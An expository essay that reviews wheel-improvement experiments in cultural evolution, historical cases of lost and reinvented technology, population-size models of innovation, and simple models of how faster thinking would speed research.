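Maxime Derex, Jean-François Bonnefon, Robert Boyd and Alex Mesoudi published the first wheel experiment in 2019. Boyd had helped develop the cultural niche hypothesis. The participants were students in Lille, France. The wheel had four spokes, each with a weight that could be set in any of 12 positions, which gives 12^4, or 20,736, possible arrangements. A student chose an arrangement on a computer, an experimenter set the weights to match, and a computer timed the wheel as it rolled about a metre down a track.

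The time the wheel takes to roll downhill depends on its moment of inertia and the position of its centre of mass. Placing the weights closer to the hub lowers the moment of inertia, which makes the wheel easier to turn. A wheel that is heavier towards the top and the downhill side gets a better start. But moving a weight outwards to shift the centre of mass also makes the wheel harder to turn, so the fastest wheel is a compromise between the two.

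The students worked in 14 chains of five. Each student had five trials, and the next student in the chain saw the last two arrangements and their speeds before starting. Students earned money for their own wheels and for the next student's, so they had a reason to pass on good ones. After the trials, each student predicted which wheel would be faster in each of ten pairs. The wheels differed in moment of inertia in five of the pairs and in centre of mass in the other five.

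Scientific American reports that the average speed rose from 123.6 metres an hour in the first generation to 145.7 in the fifth. The highest possible speed was about 154, so the chains closed nearly three-quarters of the gap between the early wheels and the best possible one. But the average score on the ten pairs went from 4.6 to 4.5 over the same generations. Derex told the magazine that the students had no clue why the wheel worked.

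That goes a little too far, because someone who picked at random from the three available answers would have scored only 3.3. The data are also consistent with some learning. The estimated change in score was −0.04 points per generation, with a 95% interval from −0.34 to 0.25, so over the four steps from the first student to the fifth, the average score could have fallen by as much as 1.4 points or risen by up to 1.

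The students also searched selectively. Each chain had only 25 trials, enough to test about one in 830 possible arrangements. Most of the wheels had their centre of mass either at the hub or towards the top and the downhill side, where it helps. Olivier Morin, who studies cultural evolution and was not involved in the research, told Scientific American that learners "do not tinker at random", and noted that the students avoided changes that would have reduced both acceleration and speed.

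The experiment doesn't show that people could have improved the wheel with no understanding at all, because the students started with some useful intuitions. Those intuitions stayed about the same while the wheels improved, but they may still have been necessary. In *Technical reasoning alone does not take humans this far*, Derex and Boyd say they never claimed that reasoning plays no role. They claim that a technology can improve without a matching improvement in anyone's understanding of it.

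### Inherited theories

In another 14 chains, each student also wrote a theory for the next one by completing the sentence "The wheel covers the distance faster when" in fewer than 340 characters. If students had learned something that the speeds alone did not convey, these theories should have helped their successors.

Inheriting a theory made little difference to the wheels, which improved at about the same rate as before. Of the 56 students who inherited a theory, 15 received one about inertia, 17 received one about the centre of mass, and only six received one that covered both. The other 18 received irrelevant theories. Students who inherited an inertia theory mostly built compact, balanced wheels. They did better than other students on the pairs that tested inertia and worse on the pairs that tested the centre of mass. Students who inherited a centre-of-mass theory moved the top and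 downhill weights outwards, and their scores showed the opposite pattern.

The theories probably had this effect by narrowing what students tried. Some students who inherited no theory happened to build only balanced wheels, and they too understood inertia better than the centre of mass. Derex said that people "get stuck with a partially correct solution".

Understanding scores in the chains with theories started lower but rose by about 0.44 points per generation relative to the chains without theories, with an interval from 0.03 to 0.81. The last students in the chains with theories finished slightly ahead. The experimenters gave this result little weight, but someone who believes in technical reasoning would expect it.

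In *Social learning preserves both useful and useless theories by canalizing learners’ exploration*, Derex, Bonnefon and colleagues (2025) later gave people theories about a physical system that ranged from accurate to misleading. The theory people inherited limited both the solutions they tried and the theories they went on to write, whether or not it was accurate. The paper also mentions an example from engineering, in which an early, arbitrary decision about how to attach turbine blades in aircraft engines made the disc overheat and went unnoticed for many years. Thinking faster would not obviously free anyone from such a theory, since a person who never doubts it may only explore the same small region of designs sooner.

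### The answer that was always wrong

François Osiurak's group in Lyon saw the Lille result as a direct challenge to their view. They re-examined the test of understanding, as one member recounts in *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel*. For each pair of wheels, students could answer "wheel 1", "wheel 2" or "no difference", but "no difference" was never correct. If students assumed that each answer would be right about equally often, they might have chosen "no difference" for about a third of the pairs and lost those points whatever they knew.

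A student who did that could score at most about 6.7 out of 10, so a score of 4.5 would mean the student was right about two-thirds of the remaining pairs. If later students were right about 80% of them, the score would rise only to 5.3, and a change that small could easily go undetected with 14 chains.

However, someone who doesn't understand the wheel can also honestly answer "no difference". A student who believes that only the weights' distance from the hub matters should expect two wheels that differ only in their centre of mass to be equally fast. Without the "no difference" option, the student has to guess and will be right half the time. Including the option therefore lowers scores, but it also helps identify students who don't know that the centre of mass matters.

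The Lyon group built their own wheel, with a steel axle in place of the wooden one. They wrote two new tests of 24 questions, each with four possible answers and no "no difference" option, and added a control group who never worked with the wheel. The wheels again became faster over the generations, but this time understanding rose too. Högberg, Lombard and colleagues (2024) add in *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment* that people in the Lyon experiment who inherited nothing also came to understand the wheel better by working on it, while those who had not worked on it understood it less well.

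These results, published in 2021, make it hard to argue that people learn nothing from improving a device, but they do not establish that the learning caused the improvement. People late in a chain inherit better wheels, and they may learn how the wheel works by seeing which ones are fast. Their understanding would then be a result of the improvement, even if it rose in step with the wheels' speed.

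### A third run in Gothenburg

Högberg and colleagues repeated the experiment with 90 students and staff at the University of Gothenburg, in three groups of six chains. All participants wrote theories for their successors. One group otherwise followed the Lille procedure. In another, the experimenter asked participants after their second and fourth trials to explain their reasoning, in case talking about the task helped them understand it. The third group passed on their two best arrangements instead of their last two.

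Speed rose by an average of 0.87 metres an hour per trial, or about 21 metres an hour over a whole chain. The changes in procedure made little difference, and the three groups had similar results by the fourth generation. In all three cities, newcomers' first wheels were often a little slower than the ones they inherited, apparently because they wanted to try their own ideas. People in the fourth generation still came close to the maximum speed each time.

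The Gothenburg team used the same ten pairs of wheels as the Lille team but removed the "no difference" option. Scores still rose only slightly, so that option is unlikely to be the whole reason why the Lille team found no increase in understanding. The new Lyon tests, which had more than twice as many questions, may have been better at detecting an increase.

The written theories, however, improved over the first four generations. Högberg and colleagues rated each one from 0 to 4 for correct information about inertia and the centre of mass, and the ratings rose by 0.39 points per generation. Better theories were associated with faster wheels. Scores on the ten pairs were not related to wheel speed or to the quality of the theories. Högberg and colleagues conclude that the original test was flawed because people had to compare wheels after practising building them.

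Another possible explanation is that someone who inherits a good theory can copy it, perhaps with a small addition, without being able to use it to compare two unfamiliar wheels. Theories could then improve along a chain as the wheels do. If so, the rise in ratings shows that the chains accumulated correct statements, but it is less clear how much each person understood.

The ratings fell in the fifth generation. Högberg and colleagues attribute this to a lack of motivation, since these participants knew that nobody would read what they wrote, whereas the students in Lille did not know how long their chains were. The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for a steady rise then comes from only four generations.

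Högberg and colleagues are also sceptical of the whole method. Participants moved sliders on a screen and never touched the wheel, and at first they often failed to notice the real one in front of them. They had all learned basic physics at school. Bow makers, by contrast, handle their materials from childhood, and their families may go hungry if the bows are bad. Above all, an experiment cannot test invention if it gives people no chance to invent anything. The team concludes that the experiment shows what people do but little about how they think, and that nobody can separate social learning from technical or causal reasoning.

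### Removing anything to understand

Saral and colleagues found a way to separate them at least partly, by varying how much there was to understand. The earlier experiments checked whether understanding rose along with performance, which cannot measure how much understanding contributed. Saral and colleagues recruited 900 people online for two experiments, each with 30 chains of five people in each of three conditions.

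One group adjusted the weights on a simulated wheel and watched it roll. A second group adjusted four sliders without knowing that they represented the weights, and received the same payments as for the wheel. A third group saw the same sliders, but a computer had randomly assigned a payment to each arrangement. These payments stayed the same throughout a chain, but similar arrangements had unrelated payments. The maximum payment was 40 pence per trial.

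| What participants saw | What set the payment | Gain per generation, experiment 1 | Gain per generation, experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated wheel | Physics of the wheel | 1.23 pence | 0.74 pence |
| Unexplained sliders | Physics of the wheel | 1.61 pence | 1.01 pence |
| Unexplained sliders | Random assignment | 1.29 pence | 0.97 pence |

When payments were random, participants had no hints about which arrangements would work. Each generation still did better than the last, because someone who happened on a good arrangement could pass it on, and the next person could return to it if nothing else worked. This is the clearest evidence from these experiments that keeping what works can be enough for improvement.

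People whose sliders were based on real physics earned about 11 pence more per trial than the random group in the first experiment and about 4 pence more in the second. However, the two groups' rates of improvement per generation were not clearly different.

Part of the 11 pence was luck. Many people began by setting all four sliders at equal distances, perhaps because it looked neat. With four equal weights, such a wheel always rolls and earns 22.6 pence on average. Only 32% of unbalanced wheels roll, and they earn an average of 8.4 pence when the failures are included. Saral and colleagues therefore made one weight twice as heavy as the others in the second experiment, and paid people for the slowest wheel that would still roll. Setting the sliders at equal distances no longer gave people an advantage, but they still benefited from having something to understand.

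Most of that benefit came in the first three generations. After that, the best arrangements were close to ones where the wheel didn't move at all. A rough idea of which way to move a weight helped at first, but people couldn't tell from it when to stop. Saral and colleagues conclude that causal reasoning speeds up early progress and becomes less useful as a design approaches its best form.

People with a partial understanding of the device skipped some early rounds of testing but few later ones. A fuller understanding would have let them skip many more. Saral and colleagues based their simulation on the equations of the wheel's motion, which a computer could use to calculate the payment for each of the 20,736 arrangements. In the first experiment, the best arrangement had the top weight in position 5, the downhill weight in position 3 and the other two next to the hub. Anyone with those equations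 and a computer could have found it without rolling a wheel. The diminishing value of understanding therefore applies to the vague ideas that people form in five trials, and it need not hold for a mind that can calculate the result.

### Whether technical reasoning is a special ability

People who saw the wheel did no better than those who saw only sliders with the same payments. This is a problem for Osiurak and Reynaud's view that technical reasoning is a specific ability to think about physical things. Knowing that the task involved a wheel did affect where people started. Many of them correctly moved the centre of mass towards the top, and towards the downhill side for a fast wheel or the uphill side for a slow one. But the people who saw only sliders found the same regions by noticing which changes increased their payment.

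Heyes, in *The cognitive reality of causal understanding*, had already questioned whether technical reasoning is a distinct process that developed alongside tools. It may instead be ordinary reasoning applied to tools. If so, the evidence shows only that people use their general abilities when they deal with tools, which is unsurprising. *The technical-reasoning network is recruited when people observe others make or teach how to make tools* uses brain imaging to address the question, but Heyes notes that a specialised part of the brain can support a general psychological process. The slider results also suggest ordinary reasoning, though a task that people can solve in 25 trials may be too easy to reveal a special ability.

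Which view is right matters for the argument about machines. If technology depends on general reasoning, there is some reason to expect a machine that reasons well about other things to be good at technology too. But if technology depends on a separate sense of how objects behave, a machine could be excellent at matrix puzzles and still be poor at engines.

### From a wheel to a kayak

Real devices have many more interacting parts. The Lille team argued that this made their experiment a cautious test, because people who cannot understand a wheel with two relevant properties are even less likely to understand a bow. *Cultural evolution* (2021) reports that Hadza hunters have an incomplete understanding of their own bows. But complexity also makes it harder to improve a device by trial and error. A device with ten parts, each with 12 positions, has about 62 billion arrangements, and a chain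 that tried them without any idea where to look would be very unlikely to find one of the few best.

Derex and Boyd argue that laboratory objects are so simple that people can learn an unrealistic amount by looking at them for a few undisturbed minutes. They doubt that anyone could work out how to build an Inuit kayak from driftwood and sealskin without help. Even someone who did would also need warm clothes and a harpoon, and would not have the time and energy to invent all three.

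Boyd also told Scientific American about an earlier computer experiment in which people built virtual totem poles and had to make tools to make better tools. He said that people who could learn from others had a greater advantage as the task became more complicated. Derex, Edmiston and colleagues (2024), in *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study of cultural evolution*, gave the same task to 570 people. In chains, scores rose from one generation to the next, and larger groups did better than smaller ones. These results show the value of inheriting other people's discoveries, but people can also understand what they inherit.

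The Lille experiment did not include students who worked alone for 25 trials, so it is unclear how much the chains gained from having five people. One person might have done as well by keeping whatever worked. Derex and colleagues explain that even this comparison would be imperfect. A person working alone remembers every attempt, while each member of a chain inherits only part of what the previous member tried. But a person working alone may lose interest, having to work several times as long.

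All the wheel experiments also start after the wheel has been invented. Students could move four weights, but they could not oil the axle or replace the wheel with a ball. Saral and colleagues acknowledge that finding a new use for an existing device, or combining ideas from different fields, may require reasoning that their task did not test. Capacity may matter most for those steps.

The teams varied what participants inherited, whether participants discussed their reasoning and whether there was anything to understand, but not how fast people thought. In Lille, students could take as long as they liked over each choice but had only five trials. A student who thought twice as fast could have left earlier, but would have built a better wheel only by using the time saved to choose better arrangements.

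A time limit instead of a trial limit might have produced a different result. A session in Lille lasted about 20 minutes, and the wheel was rolling down the track for only two or three of them. Students who read, decided and set the sliders faster could have fitted in more trials, though they would still have had to wait for the experimenter to move the weights. The experimenters limited the number of trials but not the time to think, which is roughly how the objector believes real technology works.

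## What the history of invention shows

In Lille, each chain of students had 25 trials to improve a device that somebody else had invented. Outside the laboratory, people have had tens of thousands of years, but they have also had to invent the devices. If people have technology because individuals are clever enough to work out the tools they need, a group of clever people should manage reasonably well without inheriting any. Several cases of stranded explorers test this prediction, as do communities that lost the people who knew how to make things.

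### Two winters on King William Island

*The cultural niche* (Boyd, Richerson and Henrich, 2011) asks readers to imagine being marooned in November on King William Island in the Canadian Arctic, where winter months average between −25 and −35 °C. To survive there, they would need layered caribou-skin clothing, a snow house, a stone lamp that burns seal fat, a harpoon for catching seals at their breathing holes, and a bow for hunting caribou.

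The bow alone was hard to design. The simplest way to shoot a heavy arrow fast is with a long bow of springy wood such as yew, but the Inuit had only driftwood, horn and antler, so their bows had to be short. A short bow bends more sharply and so breaks more easily, and making it thicker adds to the stress. The Inuit therefore made their bows thin from front to back, wide near the centre and tapered towards the tips. Unstrung, the bows curved opposite to the way they bent when strung, which let them store more energy. The side facing away from the archer stretches as the bow bends, and wood and antler are weaker when stretched than when squeezed, so the Inuit lashed a web of woven sinew along that side. Other peoples glued the sinew on, but glue probably would not have held in the cold and damp.

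Sir John Franklin, an experienced Arctic traveller, sailed for the Arctic in 1845 with two ships, a large library and food for three years. Ice trapped the ships near King William Island. Boyd writes in *Culture* that all 129 men died, mainly of starvation and scurvy, in a place where Inuit had raised children for at least 700 years. The Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the island from 1903. He sought out the Netsilik, the Inuit who lived there, and learned from them how to make skin clothing, hunt seals and manage dogs. His crew survived and completed the first voyage through the Northwest Passage.

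Franklin's men presumably had much the same mental abilities as the Netsilik, so the difference in knowledge probably explains much of the difference in outcome, but other things differed too. The Netsilik lived in small groups because the land supports few people, and 129 men in one place might have starved even with good harpoons. Lead from their tinned food may also have weakened them. And two years is a short time to reinvent what the Inuit had developed over many generations. The expedition's fate is evidence that ordinary human capacity is not sufficient to create Arctic technology, but not that it is unnecessary. Extra speed would have helped even less. Thinking twice as fast would have given the men twice as long to consider the problem, but it would not have made their food last longer.

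A disaster in Greenland allows a closer comparison, because it deprived one community of technology it already had. In the 1820s an epidemic apparently killed the older and more knowledgeable Polar Inuit, and custom required the survivors to bury the dead with their possessions. Explorers who wintered there in 1853 and 1861 found no kayaks, bows or leisters (three-pronged fishing spears used by other Inuit). The community could not hunt caribou and caught few of the plentiful fish in its streams. People remembered the lost tools but could not recreate them. Inuit from Baffin Island brought them back in about 1862, and the Polar Inuit adopted them immediately.

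So the community went about forty years without making a bow, though it needed one and knew that bows were possible. It was small and had to spend much of its time finding food, but this is still the best evidence for the cultural school, because the people who lacked the tools were the children and grandchildren of people who had made them.

### How a population can outdo its members

Boyd, Richerson and Henrich argue in *The cultural evolution of technology* that "people don't invent complex tools, populations do." They give the example of the American felling axe, whose heavy, flat back makes it easier to swing accurately and to use as a hammer. Blacksmiths took about a century to develop it from the European axe, and the modern ship's rudder took more than five centuries to develop.

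Part of their explanation comes from the geneticist Ronald Fisher. A tiny random change to an imperfect bow has about an even chance of improving it. A large random change will probably make the bow worse, because a bow has many dimensions and few combinations of big changes lead towards the best design. Adjusting a good bow is therefore much easier than designing one from nothing, and people who inherit a good bow can start there. But Fisher's argument is about random changes. Someone who understands why bows break can choose a large change that has a good chance of working and skip many small ones.

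People can sometimes choose well without understanding why their choice works. Suppose a young man sees that his uncle's bow shoots further than his own. The uncle's bow is thicker, tapers less and has its sinew plaited differently. Only the plaiting matters, but the nephew copies all three features and gets a better bow. If he then copies another feature from the bow of the best hunter in the next village, he may end up with a better bow than either man's, though nobody has invented anything.

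However, copying can spread through a population without making it better off. In 1988 the anthropologist Alan Rogers modelled a population whose environment changes from time to time. People can either work out the best behaviour, which takes effort, or copy a random person, which takes none. Suppose the right behaviour is worth 10, the wrong one is worth nothing, and the effort of working it out subtracts 4, leaving 6. While copiers are rare they get nearly 10, so copying spreads. But copiers then increasingly copy one another, and some of what they copy is out of date. Copying stops spreading when copiers are right only 60% of the time, because they then also average 6, and the population is as well off as if nobody had ever copied.

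For culture to help, people must do more than copy. They can work things out for themselves when it is easy and copy when it is hard, add small improvements to what they inherit, or compare several teachers and follow the most successful. The first two require some individual ability to learn from the world, while the third requires only the ability to recognise success.

Real inventions usually mix these routes. Hunters in West Greenland found that they could not use guns from a kayak, because it veered off course while they took aim. In 1824 a respected hunter named Jens Reimer tried trailing a line behind his kayak, which did not work. He then fixed a partly submerged wooden plate to the stern in imitation of a European ship's rudder, but it was noisy and the fastenings tended to fail. Younger hunters made crude copies and hid them below the waterline out of embarrassment. The plates kept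 the kayak steady there, and fifty years of small changes turned them into the modern kayak's keel. Boyd and colleagues use this as an example of how innovations arise and spread. Reimer also reasoned his way to the first version, by identifying the problem, borrowing an idea from a different kind of boat and testing it, and the younger hunters then improved it by luck.

Culture also complicates premise 3, that biological evolution would have needed millennia to match human technology. Boyd and colleagues cite a comparison by Charles Perreault, who found that the dimensions of pots, stone points and houses changed about fifty times as fast per generation as those of jaws, teeth and thigh bones. The comparison measures change rather than improvement. But if traits inherited by copying change so much faster than traits inherited through genes, people could have far outpaced evolution without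 any individual being much of an inventor. So premise 3 may well be true without giving premise 4 much support.

### Population size and tools

If populations do the inventing, larger ones should invent more. Henrich and Muthukrishna (2023) argue in *What Makes Us Smart?* that larger and better connected groups innovate faster because they have more people who might hit on an idea, more ideas to combine, and less risk of losing a skill when an expert dies. They add that too much connection can slow a group down, because everyone may adopt the same early solution. For example, over a third of the cars made in the United States in 1900 were electric, but almost none were electric after Ford's Model T beat them on price and range.

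Their evidence includes American patents from 1880 to 1940. More populous counties produced more patents per person, and the link was stronger where surnames were more varied, which the researchers took as a sign of varied backgrounds. Inventive people may have moved to such places, so to reduce that problem the researchers compared people with the same surname in different counties, and looked at immigration that depended on accidents such as famines abroad and the routes of railways. People with the same surname patented more in more diverse counties, so if that result holds up, a person's inventiveness depends partly on who lives nearby.

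Henrich had proposed a mathematical version of the argument in 2004 to explain Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. According to one reading of the archaeology, the Tasmanians' tools then slowly became simpler. In Henrich's model, everyone in each generation tries to copy the most skilled person in the last one. Most do worse than their model, but a few do better, and the change in skill per generation is

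−α + β(ε + ln N).

Here N is the number of people learning from the same pool of experts, α is the typical loss in copying, β measures how much learners vary, and ε is a constant of about 0.58. If α is seven times β, a population of about 620 can maintain the skill. If the skill is slightly harder to copy, so that α is eight times β, maintaining it takes about 1,670 people. In a smaller population, the skill gradually declines.

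Individual ability can matter a lot in Henrich's equation. Population size enters only through its logarithm, so each doubling adds the same modest amount. If learners in the second case were good enough to halve their copying losses, about 31 people could maintain a skill that would otherwise need 1,670. The ability to learn from others is a kind of capacity, though not the kind people usually mean when they credit technology to genius.

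In *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (2016), Vaesen, Collard and colleagues rejected both the model and its use. They argued that people in small societies learn mostly from their parents rather than from the most skilled person, and that population size makes no difference to skill if everyone copies a parent or does what most others do. They also pointed out that learners can make up for poor teaching by practising longer, and that a village whose net fishing gets worse need not abandon nets for hand lines. According to Leiden University's *Population size fails to explain the evolution of complex culture* (2016), the Tasmanian record itself conflicts with the model's predictions.

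In *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, Henrich, Boyd and colleagues answered the first objection well. If people copy the best expert only some of the time and copy their parents the rest of the time, skill changes more slowly but the critical population size stays the same. The effect vanishes only if people never learn from anyone but their parents, and field studies describe young people who learn from their parents first and from better hunters or healers later. Henrich, Boyd and colleagues left the Tasmanian evidence to another paper because answering the criticisms of it would take a detailed review, and they added that little in the theory depends on this one case. If so, the Tasmanian case should not count as strong support for the theory either.

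Studies have found mixed evidence that larger populations have more types of tools. Boyd and colleagues report that Michelle Kline and Boyd found a correlation of about 0.8 between the logarithms of population and number of fishing tool types across ten Pacific island societies. Two analyses of hunter-gatherers, mostly from northern parts of the Americas, found no relationship. *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, 2013) did find one among 40 groups of farmers and herders, although Mark Collard later helped write the 2016 critique.

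Henrich and colleagues explain the negative results by arguing that the theory depends on how many people share information, which a headcount does not measure when neighbouring groups mix. This is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to test, since a researcher can always suspect that the headcount was wrong. *Effective population size for culturally evolving traits* finds that the relevant number also depends on how people learn, and can be much lower than the headcount if many people copy the same person. Modellers also disagree about what counts as complexity. *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture* lists three definitions, based on usefulness, difficulty of copying and number of parts.

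A correlation between population and tools also doesn't establish that larger populations produce more tools, because tools help populations grow. The Polar Inuit declined in number while they lacked bows and kayaks and increased after they got them back. And a larger population contains both more exceptionally able individuals and more people to learn from, so the correlation wouldn't show which of the two mattered.

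### Reasoning on the spot

*The Cognitive Niche* (Pinker, 2010) makes the opposing case. Plants and animals defend themselves with poison, armour and speed, which take many generations to evolve. People get past those defences within a lifetime by reasoning about cause and effect, cooperating and talking to one another. They imagine how a trap would work, build it and adjust it.

His best example comes from the anthropologist Napoleon Chagnon, who watched Yanomamö hunters smoke an armadillo out of its burrow. They lit material from an old termite nest at one entrance, sealed the other entrances when smoke came out, and listened at the ground for movement. They dug several holes but found nothing. One man tore down a vine, tied a knot in the end, pushed it into the burrow and twirled it so that the knot made a noise, while the others marked where they heard it. He broke the vine off at the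 entrance and laid it along the ground above the burrow. They dug where they had heard the knot and found the armadillo on the first attempt.

The hunters had probably inherited the smoking technique, and the vine may or may not have been a new idea. But this is capacity in the sense that the objector and the proponent needed to discuss. Although digging faster would also have helped, it would not have shown the hunters where to dig. Measuring the burrow did, and it saved them from digging an unknown number of further holes.

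Boyd and colleagues do not deny that people reason like this. They think people are probably better than chimpanzees at planning and understanding causes, but argue that this is not enough to explain human success. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages* also defends the cultural view. It gives individual learning and creativity a key role, but holds that modest intelligence applied over many generations produces more than any single genius could.

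The same paper gives an example where individual reasoning would do harm. Bitter manioc, a root crop, contains cyanide, and people soak and toast it in a long process to make it edible. Even amounts of cyanide too small to taste cause serious illness over time. A cook who left out a step, tasted the result and felt fine would reasonably conclude that the step was unnecessary. A cleverer cook might guess the truth but would still need years to confirm it, because the poison takes that long to act.

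Researchers have tried to separate these two abilities in experiments with apes and children. In one type, described by Boyd and colleagues, an adult opens a puzzle box to get a reward and includes some obviously unnecessary actions. Children copy everything, while chimpanzees mostly skip the unnecessary actions and so use a more efficient method. The chimpanzees look like the better problem-solvers on this task, but a child who copies everything would also learn to process manioc safely.

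Esther Herrmann and her colleagues made a broader comparison in 2007, giving many tests to chimpanzees, orangutans and two-year-old children. The children did about as well as the chimpanzees on problems about space, quantity and cause, but much better on social tasks such as learning a solution by watching someone. This suggests that social learning gives children their early advantage. It is weaker evidence about adults, who understand causes far better than two-year-olds do. The children's scores also reflect two years of human upbringing, not just biology.

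Social learning may first require some individual capacity. *Representational capacity shapes both the “whether” and “how” of social learning* concludes that social learning does not take hold among agents that represent the world too poorly, because their behaviour gives others nothing reliable to copy. Migliano and Vinicius (2022) emphasise social life instead in *The origins of human cumulative culture*. They think cooperation with unrelated people and frequent movement between camps created the conditions in which skills for copying, teaching and combining ideas evolved.

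Much of this dispute depends on whether learning from other people counts as intelligence. By Chollet's definition it largely would, since someone who picks up a skill from one demonstration learns very efficiently. Under that definition, Premise 4 looks plausible when people are compared with chimpanzees. The premise looks much weaker if intelligence means working things out alone, and none of these experiments supports it if intelligence means thinking faster.

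### Several inventors at once

Different people often invent the same thing independently at about the same time. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 such cases and asked whether inventions are inevitable. Robert Merton later argued that such simultaneous discovery is the normal pattern in science. Henrich and Muthukrishna give calculus, the telephone, radio and natural selection as examples, and conclude that the ideas already in circulation matter more than any single genius.

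That conclusion is right about single geniuses. If Charles Darwin had died young, the world would still have had the theory of natural selection from Alfred Russel Wallace. But both men were exceptional naturalists, so their shared discovery doesn't show that anyone could have made it. Merton himself thought that a scientist of genius does the work of several lesser ones, which implies that greater ability can make up for having fewer scientists.

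Ability can matter a great deal to the date of an invention even when no individual inventor does. Suppose that all the ideas and materials for an invention are available, and that a thousand people are working on it, each with a one in 500 chance of succeeding in any year. On average, somebody will succeed after about six months, and a second person about six months later. Without any one of the thousand, the invention would arrive only about four hours later on average, but if all of them were twice as likely to succeed, the average wait would fall from six months to three.

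When several people independently invent the same thing at about the same time, the most likely explanation is that the last missing ingredient had recently become available and many people could see what to do with it. Greater ability could then have saved little time on that step, such as three months after a century of waiting for better steel. But the ingredients were inventions too, so small savings could add up. If each of a hundred inventions depended on the one before, saving three months on each would bring the last one forward by 25 years.

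Every inventor on these lists was human, so we also cannot learn from them what a far more capable mind would have done with fewer ingredients. The lists are evidence about how much one able person adds when many others have the same knowledge.

### From roller to wheel

There is no record of who invented the wheel, and it may not have had a single inventor. *Reconstructing the invention of the wheel using computational structural analysis and design* (Alacoque, Bulliet and James, 2024) argues that copper miners in the Carpathian Mountains of eastern Europe developed it in stages from about 3900 BC.

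The miners started with loose rollers under a heavy box. Rollers reduce friction, but someone has to keep carrying them from the back to the front, which is awkward in a narrow tunnel. The miners' first innovation was to hold the rollers in sockets under the box, so that they travelled with it. This brought back some friction, because each roller now rubbed against its socket, but the miners could smooth and grease that surface, unlike the ground. Grooves in the roller would have kept the grease in place.

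The second innovation was to thin the middle of the roller until it became an axle with a wheel at each end. The force needed to push the cart is

P = μWk / √(1 + μ²(1 − k²)),

where W is the weight of the loaded cart without its wheels, μ measures the friction in the socket, and k is the radius of the axle divided by that of the wheel. For a plain roller, k is 1 and P is simply μW. With μ at 0.3, pushing a 100-kilogram load takes as much force as lifting 30 kilograms. If the axle is a tenth as thick as the wheel, it takes as much as lifting 2.9. Every reduction in the axle's thickness helps, so miners could have reached the wheel by small steps. The third innovation, wheels that turn separately from the axle, came about 500 years later and made it easier to go round corners. The earlier design was good enough for miners because they could dig their tunnels straight.

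To test the second step, Alacoque and colleagues gave a computer program a solid roller and set it to reduce both the pushing force and the amount the wood bends, using a fixed quantity of wood. They did not give it a wheel design. Over 776 rounds, two grooves appeared and deepened, the middle narrowed, and the ends became wheels.

This shows that gradual improvements could lead to the wheel, but not that anyone invented it that way. Alacoque and colleagues looked for a goal and a starting design that would produce a wheel. In each round the program used the equations to calculate which small changes would help, whereas a miner could only notice whether a cart seemed easier to push. The archaeological evidence is suggestive. The Boleráz people, who lived in the region by 3600 BC, left more than 150 clay mugs in the shape of four-wheeled wagons. The mugs show no sign of a yoke for animals,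 and some have sides that resemble basketwork. But nobody has found direct evidence of rollers in the region.

The program also covered only the step that suits gradual improvement. Somebody had to think of putting rollers in sockets, and later of freeing the wheels from the axle, and neither change consisted of making an existing part slightly thinner. The sockets increased friction at first, so anyone who judged designs by friction alone would have rejected them. If individual capacity mattered to the invention of the wheel, it probably mattered most for those two changes.

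The mine mattered as well, because heavy ore and narrow, straight tunnels gave people in the Carpathians a reason to put up with a cart that could hardly turn. Knowing about wheels was evidently not enough to make people use them for transport. People in places as far apart as Fiji and Assyria used rollers, and craftsmen in ancient Mexico made small wheeled figures, though archaeologists have found no carts there.

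### Why history cannot settle premise 4

Historians can compare people with similar brains but very different inherited knowledge, such as Franklin's crew and the Netsilik, or the Polar Inuit before and after the epidemic, and in these cases knowledge makes an enormous difference. They cannot find two populations with the same tools, teachers and traditions but very different mental capacity. Comparing people with chimpanzees does not isolate capacity, because chimpanzees differ in culture too. So history provides good evidence about the effects of changing culture but almost none about the effects of changing intelligence alone.

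If technology depends on something like the product of speed and capacity, asking which is mainly responsible may make no more sense than asking whether a field's area comes mainly from its length or its width.

Culture also changes people's ability to solve problems, which a historian would want to hold constant. Henrich and Muthukrishna point out that people inherit counting systems, fractions and standards of evidence as well as tools, and that these make individuals better at solving problems. They think the human brain grew larger mainly because there was more and more to learn from others.

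## Models of how much faster thinking would speed up research

Economists can double the speed of thought in a model and hold everything else fixed, which historians cannot do with real populations. But the economists have to guess how much of research consists of thinking.

### Shorter rounds or fewer rounds

Suppose, for illustration, that a project alternates between thinking, which takes 30% of the time, and building and testing, which take 70%. If everyone thinks twice as fast, thinking takes 15% of the original time and the whole project takes 85%, so the project is 1/0.85, or about 1.18, times as fast. If thinking takes no time at all, the project still takes 70% of the original time, so it is about 1.43 times as fast. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. In general, if thinking takes a share f of the time and becomes s times as fast, the project becomes 1 / (1 − f + f/s)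 times as fast.

Suppose the engineers think no faster but are better at judging which designs are worth building, so they need only two rounds. The project is then five times as fast.

The first result supports the objector on LessWrong, who doubted that thinking the same thoughts in half the time would double the pace of technology. Even if thinking took 90% of the time, doubling its speed would make the project only 1.82 times as fast. Whether better judgement would help more than faster thinking depends on how many rounds it saves. Saving one round in ten makes the project 1.11 times as fast, which is less than the gain from thinking twice as fast. Better judgement has to save more than three rounds in ten to speed up the project more than instant thought would.

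The calculation also assumes that fast thinkers use the time they save to finish each round sooner. They could instead think for as long as before and do twice as much thinking. Each round would then take as long as it does now, so this would save more time only if the extra thought reduced the ten rounds to fewer than 8.5. For someone who thinks a million times faster, extra thought takes almost no time. The limit of 1.43 therefore applies only if more thought of the same kind saves no rounds, and people disagreed about whether it would when they discussed sped-up dogs and physicists.

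### The equation for new ideas

The economist Charles Jones published the standard equation for the growth of technology in 1995. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, writes it as

Ȧ = δ · R^λ · A^(1−β).

A is the level of technology, and Ȧ is the amount research adds to it each year. R is the amount of research, which in the simplest version is the number of researchers. δ is a constant that sets the overall pace. λ is at most 1 and accounts for duplicated work. If λ is 0.5, doubling the pace takes four times as many researchers. β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1 and R stays the same, A rises by the same absolute amount each year, so its percentage growth halves by the time A doubles.

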